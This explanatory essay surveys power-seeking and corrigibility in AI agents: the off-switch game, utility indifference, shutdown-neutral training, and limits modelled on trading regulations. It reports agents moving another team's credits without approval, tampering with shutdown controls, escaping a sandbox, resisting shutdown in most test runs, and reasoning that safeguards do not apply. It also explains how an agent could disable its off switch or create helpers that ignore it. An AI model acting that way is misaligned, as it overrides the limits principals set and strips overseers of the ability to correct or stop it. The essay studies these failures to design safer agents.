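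In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proves that power is a convergent subgoal in several senses, but also that one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, the password to a cloud backup and a larger computing budget each let an agent do things that the other does not. The prediction that agents will seek power becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which serves almost any goal better than the alternatives, but an agent cleaning up a folder has no such chance. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the whole argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

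Much of this debate is about whether AI will disempower humanity, which requires an agent to want a great deal of power and to accept terrible harm to get it. Thorstad gives the example that he would like more money but would not rob a bank for it, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that states seek power without destroying all their competitors. These examples are good reasons to doubt that some power-seeking will lead to catastrophe, but they don't cast doubt on whether an agent will use a password it finds, a much smaller claim that experiments can test.

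### Deadlines, spending caps and small tasks

A principal might hope that a modest goal removes an agent's incentive to gain resources. In Gallow's example, an agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stockpiling resources would be irrational for this agent because it would delay the delivery.

A small task removes an agent's incentive to acquire resources that take a long time to get, but not resources it can get quickly. Suppose a job takes W hours on one machine, and the agent can stop for T hours to get a second machine and then work twice as fast. The job then takes T + W/2 hours, which is quicker whenever W is more than 2T. If getting the machine takes two hours, the agent has no reason to get it for a job of under four hours. If the agent only needs a minute to find the machine's login details in a nearby file, using it saves time on any job longer than two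 minutes.

A deadline can work in either direction. In the theorem's terms, impatience weakens the pull of open options. With the random rewards described above, the corridor is the better choice with probability

1/2 + γ/4

which is 75% for a very patient robot and only 50% for one that cares about nothing but the next step. But a deadline on a real job can also create a need. Take a ten-hour job and a second machine that takes two hours to obtain, so that the agent could finish in seven. With a deadline of twelve hours, the agent can manage without the machine. With a deadline of six, the machine would not save it. With a deadline of eight, the agent can succeed only by getting the machine.

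A spending cap limits only the money an agent can spend. An agent that reaches the cap may still be able to use another team's computing time, and the cap gives it a reason to look for such substitutes. That reason goes away only if the agent treats the cap as part of what the principal wants, rather than as an obstacle to the goal.

Bostrom points out that an agent could keep gathering resources even when its task is small. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then gather more resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. If there is a 1% chance of a mistake and each check halves the remaining chance, the first check adds 0.5 percentage points to the probability of success, the second adds 0.25, and so on. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an agent that cares only about that probability never stops checking.

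As Bostrom says, the argument works only if checking has no downside for the agent and the agent has nothing better to do. If each check is as bad for the agent as a 0.1 percentage point drop in its chance of success, the agent stops after three checks. A principal can make the agent stop by giving time and money value in the goal, or by saying how sure the agent needs to be. Even then, the agent may want outside access for the three checks worth making.

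### Experiments with ordinary tasks

Language models are not the perfect optimisers that the theorem assumes, so experiments are needed to find out whether they seek resources. Early tests measured behaviour only loosely related to resource-seeking. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of such research, describes one in which AI agents faced a powerful chess program and sometimes rearranged the pieces to give themselves an advantage. They did this more often when their instructions warned that fair play would not beat the program. The agents cheated but gained nothing they could use for another purpose. InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks, uses a judge model to score answers for signs of reasoning about matters such as hacking, self-copying and deception. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) points out that a high score does not show that a model has a corresponding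 goal, or that it would behave the same way in another context.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested ten models on tasks closer to ordinary work. Each of the seven office-style command-line jobs had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to run short of budget, and the agent can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to submit a computing job before a deadline and can use an account with higher privileges than its own. In others, the shortcut is to tamper with maintenance or shutdown controls. A program checked the state of the system afterwards, so the main results do not depend on what the models wrote about their motives.

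The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Each job came in eight versions, with 210 runs of each version. The rates below are calculated from the published totals and differences.

| Version | Took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, with monitoring | 2.9% |
| The same, with critical stakes | 1.9% |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 1.4% |
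| Rule about the shortcut left vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

The headline figure includes 86 cases, but in 18 of them the agent had permission, so it did not overreach. Where the rule was clear and the official route was open, agents broke the rule in 17 of 840 runs, or 2.0%. Raising the stakes had almost no effect on how often agents broke the rule. Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, which fits the incidents in the cybersecurity tests.

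The two versions with permission are the most informative about instrumental convergence. Even with permission, agents rarely took the shortcut when it didn't help with the task. An agent that collected credits or access because they are useful for almost any goal would have had a reason to take them anyway. These agents seem to have taken what the task required. But the tasks were short, so the agents had little opportunity to use a surplus later.

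In the budget job, the official route was blocked and the agent was 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 moved exactly 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out afterwards, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Across the whole test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took a shortcut. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about 17% of runs and accounted for two thirds of all cases. Three of the seven jobs, including the budget job, produced 73 of the 86 cases. The job with the privileged account was not one of those three.

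Ignorance of the rules explains few of the cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed all 86 and judged that 83 were shortcuts to completing the task. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy before acting. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three worst jobs, again with the official route blocked, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle. Most of the remaining cases came from the budget job, where a single command would still solve the problem.

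### Reaching outside the sandbox

There is less evidence from monitored use. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that one type of unwanted action appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and that these actions served the user's task rather than an independent goal. But an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment it was meant to stay in, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident as low in severity. The rate may be low partly because most tasks probably don't give an agent a security gap to exploit. A principal can therefore reduce the risk, whatever the model's disposition, by removing stray passwords and giving each key only the permissions it needs, which PocketOS had not done.

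## Stopping, asking and accepting correction

Removing passwords left within an agent's reach limits it whether or not it cooperates, but stopping a capable agent may require some cooperation. An agent that cares only about its task has a reason to refuse, as Omohundro's chess-playing robot does. A principal usually lets the agent decide when to stop and when to ask, but rarely intends to let it choose whether to obey a correction.

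### Requirements for a correctable agent

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. They list four minimum requirements:

- The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a stop button, or at least reports the damage.
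- It preserves people's ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates other agents. Any agents it creates must be corrigible too.

The requirement about other agents matters even for small jobs. Suppose the folder assistant starts a helper to search the cloud backup for duplicates. If the user presses stop and only the assistant halts, the helper can keep deleting files.

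It can also be unclear what stopping involves. Soares and colleagues describe an agent putting up a building. If it lets go of the heavy machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby, but if it first takes down what it has built, part of it must keep running for hours or days. For the share order, "stop" could mean placing no new orders, or also cancelling those already waiting in the market. The command must also come from the right person. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing how agents respond to shutdown requests, identifies the trusted operator by a cryptographic key and lets the agent request a signature check before responding.

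### Compensating an agent for shutdown

Soares and colleagues then studied a smaller problem, an agent with one stop button. Let N be its score for the normal task and S its score for shutting down properly. The simplest design uses N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does.

The size of S is hard to choose. If the task is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 2, the agent gains by making a button press less likely, perhaps by hiding its mistakes. If shutdown is worth 15, it gains by provoking a press, and might do harm on purpose to get one. A designer could set the two values equal at the start, but they would become unequal as the agent's prospects changed.

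*Utility indifference*, a technique developed by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's co-authors, keeps the two equal by adding a compensation term to S. For each action a, the term is

f(a) = E[ N | not pressed, a ] − E[ S | pressed, a ]

In the example f is 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent expects 10 whether or not somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and that it will not accept any loss on its normal task to make a press more or less likely.

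For the same reason, it will not accept any loss to keep the button working. Suppose the agent is about to create a helper, and making the helper obey the button takes slightly longer:

| Choice | Normal score N | Shutdown score S | Compensation f | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper that obeys the button | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Helper that ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

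The compensation fully cancels the designer's huge penalty for the disobedient helper, so the agent creates that helper to gain 0.1. It also would not give up 0.1 to repair a broken button. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Utility indifference* lists making the agent want to preserve the switch as one aim of this research, but the formula does not achieve it.

Indifference also makes the agent plan, before any press, as if nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent expects 5 if it simply watches, but 10 if it builds a device that presses its own button on tails, because it counts only the outcomes in which the button stays unpressed, and those are now all heads. A trading program with this flaw might arrange to be shut down whenever the price fell. Soares and colleagues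 suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might fix this, but they consider the refund problem harder because it is fairly central to the technique.

They are also sceptical of simply penalising deception or interference with the button. The agent would still gain by misleading people, so it would have a reason to look for ways to do so that the designer's definition of deception doesn't cover.

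### The value of asking

An agent might instead accept correction because the human knows something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

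Suppose a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The human can tell which, but the agent can't.

- Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Stopping yields 0.
- Deferring to a perfect judge yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

If the judge errs with probability e, blocking a good plan or approving a bad one, deferring yields

0.8 × 10(1 − e) − 0.2 × 20e = 8 − 12e

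This is better than acting as long as e is below 1/3. At e = 0.1 its value is 6.8, so asking is worthwhile if the loss from asking, including the delay and the human's time, is less than 2.8.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent that lets a perfectly rational human decide whether to stop it never does worse than one that acts or stops on its own, and that it does strictly better if it thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad. Waiting for the human helps only if the human's decision depends on the plan's value. If the off switch were pressed at random, the agent would do at least as well by choosing for itself. Their example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the child an off switch.

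*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reworks the game for an agent that cannot always trust the human to be rational. The kind of mistake the human makes matters as well as the number. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. Such a reviewer might block the good plan 12% of the time but approve the bad one only 2% of the time, which would make deferring worth about 7.0. By contrast, only 13.6% of the testers in Anthropic's permission experiment refused a plainly dangerous command. A reviewer who approved 97% of good plans and 86.4% of bad ones would make deferring worth about 4.3, barely more than the 4 from acting without asking, and a small delay would cancel the difference.

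### When the agent has no doubts

The value of asking also depends on how much doubt the agent has. If the plan is bad with probability p, and acting is still better than stopping, asking a perfect judge is worth 20p more than acting without asking. Asking a judge who errs with probability e is better than acting without asking only if e is below 2p / (1 + p).

| Chance that the plan is bad | Value of acting | Gain from a perfect judge | Asking helps if the judge errs less than |
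|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4 | 33% of the time |
| 10% | 7 | 2 | 18% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0% | 10 | 0 | Never helps |

An agent that is certain of the goal and of its plan's value gains nothing by deferring to the human. If it also thinks the human might err, it does better by disabling its off switch. Designers who fix a goal in advance can create this situation by accident if the agent treats the goal as a complete statement of what the human wants.

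But a fixed goal doesn't have to remove every doubt. The folder assistant can be sure that the user wants a tidy folder and still be unsure whether .env.old is clutter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even an agent that knew the human's values exactly might lack some fact the human knows. So a principal can settle the goal, provided the agent stays uncertain about the implied limits and the effects of its plan.

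An agent that watches its principal for long enough may become nearly certain of what the principal wants, and then it has almost no reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the agent can learn only from the human's decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also warns that an agent has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what a person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

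*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that an agent that has learned its principal's wishes correctly can do without correction only if its designers made no serious mistakes. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) Suppose a programming error flips a sign, so that the agent values the bad outcome at +20 instead of −20. The agent then thinks the plan is worth either 10 or 20. Nothing the human tells it about which case applies can make the plan look bad, so it will treat an order to stop as a mistake by the human.

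In Carey's example, the agent has a 10% chance of a sign error, and half of the faulty agents cause a loss of 50. Those losses lower the average by 2.5, while no run can gain more than 2. The agent is therefore not worth running, whatever the human does, even with a stop command that it is free to ignore. If obedience is hard-coded, the average can be positive, and one simple strategy for the human yields +0.9. But if the agent can avoid situations where the command works, the average can become negative again.

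An earlier example from Soares and colleagues shows why more learning may not help. Programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting to steer it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The agent learns whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it still resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging them, because it treats the programmers' complaints as information about its existing goal rather than as evidence that the goal is wrong.

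Designers could keep the agent uncertain on purpose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent with more doubt than the evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss is larger when it has more options. Carey adds that the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is far too much to compute. Some doubt can survive without such measures. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an agent remains uncertain of the goal after seeing a perfectly rational person take one action, if every action that suits the true goal also suits another goal. For example, a user who deletes scratch.tmp might want a tidy folder or more disk space. The remaining doubt gives the agent some reason to ask, though it may still favour the wrong goal.

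Carey prefers a small stop module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains large errors. The agent should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Utility indifference is meant to make an agent value shutdown and continued operation exactly equally. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, explains why such ties are fragile. If an agent can rank every pair of outcomes, any slight improvement to one option breaks the tie and gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown or to seek it.

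Thornley proposes training agents that lack a preference between some pairs of options. A *trajectory* is an agent's whole run, from start to shutdown. Under "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST, the agent has preferences among short runs and among long runs, but none between a short run and a long one. "Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always picks it, and lacks a preference if it picks between them at random. For example, someone can choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

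In Thornley's main example, the designers have failed and built an agent that cares only about making paperclips. The agent can either allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

| Choice | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if it comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

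An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2. An agent with no preference between run lengths compares the choices within each column. It allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip in both columns. Thornley calls this property *neutrality*, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one run length to another.

Besides POST, the proof requires that the agent's lack of preference between definite outcomes carry over to gambles. The agent must also refuse to give anything up to change the odds between outcomes it has no preference between, just as most people wouldn't bribe an ice cream seller to rig a wheel of flavours they like equally. Thornley argues that competent agents will meet this condition and will never treat any run length as strictly impossible.

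The most restrictive condition is that resisting must leave the agent worse off at one or more run lengths and better off at none. If resisting benefits the agent at every length, neutrality itself leads it to resist. This could happen in a case Carey describes, where an agent finds another use for the stop button's hardware and gains slightly by dismantling it. Thornley also aims only at shutdown, which is narrower than full corrigibility.

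*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines this idea with the off-switch game. The human sends a shutdown instruction along with information about their preferences. The agent's preferences about shutdown must not depend on its other preferences.

### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first trained simple agents this way, on small grids where they collect coins before time runs out. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger sets of grids and to a language model. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices, and its reward for a coin worth c is

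λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant below 1, i is the round number, k is the number of possible run lengths, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen its current length, and m is the most it could collect at that length. If λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run twice earns at most 0.9 for a third long run but 1.11 for a short one. Because it can't remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing a length at random and then collecting as much as it can.

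On new grids, the trained agents collected about 74% of what was available for the length they chose, compared with 64 to 67% for agents with ordinary rewards. After training, the language model, Llama-3.2-3B, chose the long run in 436 of 1,000 new cases and the short run in the rest.

A separate test offered the language model a higher expected reward for influencing its overseer in a way that reduced human oversight. The ordinary version did so in 91% of 100 cases and the neutral version in 47%. Cullen and colleagues present this as progress, but a model choosing at random would score about 50%, so the training may have taught the model to choose at random rather than to leave its overseer alone. A summary of the work with newer figures, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describes a test in which the models could pay to influence when shutdown happened, which a fully neutral agent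 would never do. Training cut the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for another.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent on a grid can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or a coin worth 4 in a long one. A neutral agent chooses each run half the time and averages 3, while an ordinary agent gets 4. If the second coin is worth 100, the neutral agent still chooses the short run half the time, so it averages 51. Cullen and colleagues score the neutral agent as perfectly useful in both cases, though they acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

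In the wider world, where the agent can't be sure when shutdown will come, Thornley expects it to act roughly like a person who was certain they couldn't influence when they die. Such an agent could still work hard for its principal, but it would not spend a dollar to renew the server it runs on if the only effect were to keep it running longer, even when the principal would gladly pay.

Thorstad also doubts that agents are as hard to stop as these theories suggest. A dog with something disgusting in its mouth would prefer to eat it, but drops it when its owner says so. An agent may also prefer to keep working but stop on request, because it takes the request as evidence that something is wrong or because it cares about what people want. In the shutdown tests Thorstad reviews, three leading models from 2025 resisted in 88 to 95% of runs, but the strongest instructions reduced resistance to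 2% or less.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that agents would resist being stopped even when continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the tests are weak evidence for that claim. Thorstad's reply is less reassuring about an agent with the kind of fault Carey describes, because that agent would not treat a request to stop as evidence against its plan.

### Ranking obedience above the task

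Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate scores in order of priority:

1. deferring to the human;
2. keeping the off-switch usable;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects, with a version of the attainable utility penalty;
5. doing the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights α₁ to α₅. If B is the largest possible gain or loss on the task, the weights must satisfy, among other conditions,

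2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

The left side is what the agent loses by acting without permission, which lowers its deference score from +1 to −1. The right side is the most it could gain from this in truthfulness, caution and task performance. Nayebi proves that with such weights, in a single round, the agent always waits for approval, leaves the switch usable, tells the truth and then does the task as well as it can. Unlike the agent in the original off-switch game, it defers even when it has no doubts.

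This agent also defers when asking is a waste of time. In the worked example, asking is worthwhile only if the penalty for asking is less than 2.8, but this agent would ask however large the penalty was. In practice, people would have to approve every step, which they do carelessly.

Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good, so proving that humans benefit requires further assumptions. The human must switch the agent off whenever its plan looks worse than shutdown, and shutdown must not be harmful on average. These conditions come from *Human Control* (2023), which formally defines the shutdown problem. The testers who approved a dangerous command did not meet the first condition.

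Another theorem covers several rounds, imperfect training and agents that create helpers. The helpers stay correctable because Nayebi defines creating a helper as copying the five scores into it. This meets the last requirement of Soares and colleagues by assumption, and engineers would still have to make sure that real helpers inherited the scores.

The theorem's other conditions are very restrictive. Let γ be the value the agent puts on a reward one step from now, relative to the same reward now. The proof requires three safety margins each to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. One of those margins is smaller than α₄, and M is more than four times α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent that discounts future rewards this steeply would hardly plan ahead. The bound on the chance of failure also contains a factor that grows with every step. At γ =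 0.1, this factor reaches 111 after three steps and about 1.1 billion after ten. On these figures, each score would have to be extraordinarily accurate for anything longer than a few steps, although Nayebi concludes that the remaining problem is the ordinary one of training each score accurately.

Attackers might also alter an agent after its release, and Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever misbehave. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that misbehaves if and only if that program eventually finishes. A checker that worked on every agent could then tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Nayebi argues that a checker can work efficiently if it looks only at a fixed number of steps, but an agent that passes could still misbehave on the next step.

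## Setting limits on what the agent decides

Nobody can yet guarantee that a capable agent will accept correction. A principal therefore needs to write down what the agent may decide, and to build barriers that restrict the agent even if it ignores these written limits. American stockbrokers have worked under similar written limits for decades.

### Choosing the time and price of a trade

Suppose a client tells a broker to sell 1,000 shares of a particular company. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokerage firms, lets the broker choose the time and price without written authority. FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts* limits this freedom to orders for "a definite amount of a specified security". A broker who wants to choose the company, the amount, or whether to buy or sell first needs the client's written authorisation, which must name the person who will decide. The firm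 must accept the arrangement in writing, approve each discretionary order promptly, and review the account often for excessive trading. This review makes sense because many brokers have earned a commission on every trade.

Even the broker's freedom to choose the time and price normally ends with the business day on which the client gave it, unless the client signs and dates a specific instruction extending it. Institutions, probably including the pension fund, can also leave the time and price to the broker on orders that stay open until the institution cancels them. The order ticket must show any use of this freedom.

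The line between timing and other decisions makes sense because timing puts less of the client's money at risk. In Almgren and Chriss's example, a typical day's move in the share price is 95 cents, so an unlucky choice of hour might cost the owner of a million shares several hundred thousand dollars. A broker who could also choose what to buy with the proceeds would put the whole $50 million at risk. The rule protects the client's account but not the market, because a client can fix both the security and the amount, as the seller in the Flash Crash did, and still place an order that disrupts trading for everybody.

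By the same standard, "clean up this folder" gives an agent a lot of discretion. It lets the agent choose which files to delete, and a broker would need written authority for that kind of choice. If the user instead writes "delete scratch.tmp and .DS_Store", the agent decides little more than the timing. The tests of coding agents suggest that the choice of object is the right one to worry about, since naming the object exactly did more to prevent mistakes than anything else in the wording.

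### OpenAI's scope of autonomy

OpenAI wants its models to agree on something similar with the user before a long task. In its October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires a "clear, mutually understood scope of autonomy" that defines three things:

- which sub-goals the agent may pursue;
- which side effects are acceptable, such as time or money spent and data or access used;
- when the agent must pause for clarification or approval.

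A product's design can set the scope of the agent's decisions. If a programmer has switched on automatic edits in a coding app, for example, the agent may change the code without asking. Otherwise the agent can negotiate the scope with the user. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London and adds, "Go ahead and book everything". The agent first proposes a budget of $4,000, three nights near Canary Wharf and a 24-hour limit for making the bookings, and asks for corrections. The user had not named a budget, but can check the proposed figure in a few seconds.

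OpenAI suggests storing the agent's limits as a record with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost, constraints on each tool, and additional details in free text. Software can check the first three fields. The free text is harder to enforce, but most of the implied limits would have to go there.

| | Brokers under FINRA's rule | Agents under OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|
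| Ordinary freedom | Time and price, for a fixed amount of a named security | The sub-goals in the agreed scope |
| Needs explicit authority | Choosing what or how much to trade | Acquiring resources, starting helper agents, hacking, deception, self-modification |
| Expiry | Usually the end of the business day | A shutdown timer in every scope |
| Record | The order ticket | A semi-structured record that the platform can audit |
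| Who can widen it | The client, in writing | The original user or developer |

An agent that cannot finish its task within its scope must report this and ask for a wider scope. OpenAI allows no exceptions, even for an action that seems in the user's interest. Any helpers must work within the same scope and obey later changes to it, including an order to stop.

The shutdown timer is useful, but it can stop the agent partway through a task, such as after it has booked the flights but not the hotel. OpenAI therefore also tells agents to prepare for a sudden stop before they do anything irreversible. They should make backups, try a dry run, and write down what they have done and how to reverse it.

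OpenAI's scope rule requires an agent to have explicit authority to acquire resources, even as a means to an end. This matters because another of OpenAI's rules forbids its models to gather computing power, data or credentials as ends in themselves, but allows them to consider doing so when this is "strictly instrumental" to following instructions. That rule alone would leave room for the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts, because an agent that borrows a password to finish its task uses it only as a means.

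OpenAI tells its models to act as if side effects are real, even in a probable simulation, unless they have explicit instructions otherwise. This is a good precaution against an agent that wrongly convinces itself that its actions have no real consequences. But in Anthropic's security tests, the prompt itself wrongly described the whole setting as a simulation, which gave the models explicit instructions otherwise. An agent following OpenAI's rule to the letter could have made the same mistake as those models.

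These are all instructions for training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow them. The instructions also have to leave agents room to be useful. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls for agents to fill in missing details on their own while controlling side effects, so a scope that covered every detail would defeat the purpose of delegating.

### What to do when the rules block the task

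Anthropic gives its Claude models more general guidance in a document it calls a constitution, published in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give a very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, and to avoid drastic or irreversible actions. Anthropic explains the considerations and relies on Claude to weigh them, rather than providing a record with fields to fill in.

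The constitution says that waiting for a human can slow a long task considerably, so Claude should look for ways to ask a question and keep working in the meantime, or make its choices easy to see and reverse. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. If an obstacle blocks the task, Claude should be wary of reasoning that happens to let it continue, especially the conclusion that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard does not apply. It may simply report that it cannot see a way to do the task as specified.

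The guidance describes the failures in the security tests almost exactly. Mythos 5 still decided that the internet around it was simulated, so the model did not reliably follow the guidance under pressure.

The constitution also covers approvals passed along a chain of agents. If a helper that lacks the authority to approve an action says a human has approved it, Claude should treat the message as a report of an approval, not as the approval itself. Otherwise, an agent could widen its own scope by mistake. For example, the folder assistant might ask a helper whether it can empty the recycle bin, and the helper, trained to be agreeable, might answer that the user would surely want that.

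In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models that should guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft forbids models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It also ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

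Microsoft's last rule is the clearest instruction any of the three companies gives for handling a blocked task, the situation in which agents have most often broken explicit limits. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well a model would follow the rule. A company that adopts it also has to be willing to sell a model that gives up more often, which Anthropic's choice between its two versions of Mythos 5 suggests is a commercial disadvantage.

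### Limits the agent cannot lift

A written rule works only if the agent follows it. Other limits work by making the forbidden action impossible. The harness can hold the scope record and compare every tool call with it before running the call:

allow the call only if the tool is on the list, and the time is before the deadline, and money spent + cost of this call ≤ maximum cost, and the call meets the tool's constraints

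If any part fails, the harness blocks the call or refers it to a person. The agent can argue against the block in its written reasoning, but this does not change the result.

The cost check can fail when several helpers work at once. Suppose the London trip has a $4,000 budget and the agents have spent $3,500. One helper wants to pay $400 for a hotel deposit and another wants to pay $300 for trains. If both check the total at the same moment, each payment fits the budget on its own, but together they bring the total to $4,200. The harness has to reserve the money for one payment before it checks the next. A separate $4,000 limit for each helper would be worse, since ten helpers could spend $40,000.

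Checking the text of a command is also unreliable. A harness might block rm, the command that deletes files, but the agent could then write a short program that deletes them another way. The agent may not be trying to evade the block, since a program is a normal way to tidy a large folder. It is safer to restrict the agent's login so that the operating system stops it from deleting the files, whatever command it uses. Security engineers call this *least privilege*, which means giving each program or person only the access the job requires. PocketOS lost its database because a key for managing web addresses could also delete storage.

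Designers can also make the agent's actions easier to reverse. A mail system can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it, and a storage service can keep deleted files for thirty days. The agent then doesn't need to judge which deletions are risky. But the delay protects the user only if somebody checks the deleted files within the thirty days and the agent doesn't have permission to erase them sooner.

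Financial regulators set similar limits before AI agents existed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers that give customers direct access to a market. The broker's systems must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like errors because of their price, their size or their duplication of earlier orders. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks. A customer's trading program therefore can't raise its own limits, and the ceiling in the delegation problem depends on the same condition.

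The European Union's equivalent for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, is more detailed. Firms must have:

- limits on the price, value and volume of each order, and on the number of messages a program can send;
- a cap on repeated trades by the same strategy, after which the system switches off until a designated employee restarts it;
- a "kill" function that can cancel any or all of the firm's waiting orders at once;
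- real-time monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds of the event.

RTS 6 also lets a firm override the block on an order, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk staff must verify the override and a designated person must authorise it. This arrangement suits AI agents well. Some blocks will be wrong, so there must be a way past them, but the trader or program that submitted the order should not decide when to use it.

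### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, creating an order worth $444 billion. In May 2024, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm a total of £61.6 million and published notices explaining what happened.

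| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| What the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| The order the trader created | $444 billion |
| Stopped by automatic blocks | $255 billion |
| Sent to an execution algorithm | $189 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The blocks that could not be overridden stopped more than half of the order. The rest went ahead because no block covered the basket as a whole, which shows why a limit on each part of a plan is a poor substitute for a limit on the total.

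The warnings failed. A pop-up listed 711 of them, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling. The trader dismissed the whole list without having to read the rest or get anyone else's approval. The firm's monitoring then took too long to escalate its alerts, and the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order. By then, European share prices had dropped sharply, with Sweden's main index briefly down by about 8%.

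The execution algorithm chose only the timing, and it seems to have worked as intended. It was designed to spread the order over the day, so less than 1% of the $189 billion had reached the market when the trader cancelled. A program that sold everything as fast as possible would have done far more damage. The limit on pace also gave a person time to notice that the goal was wrong.

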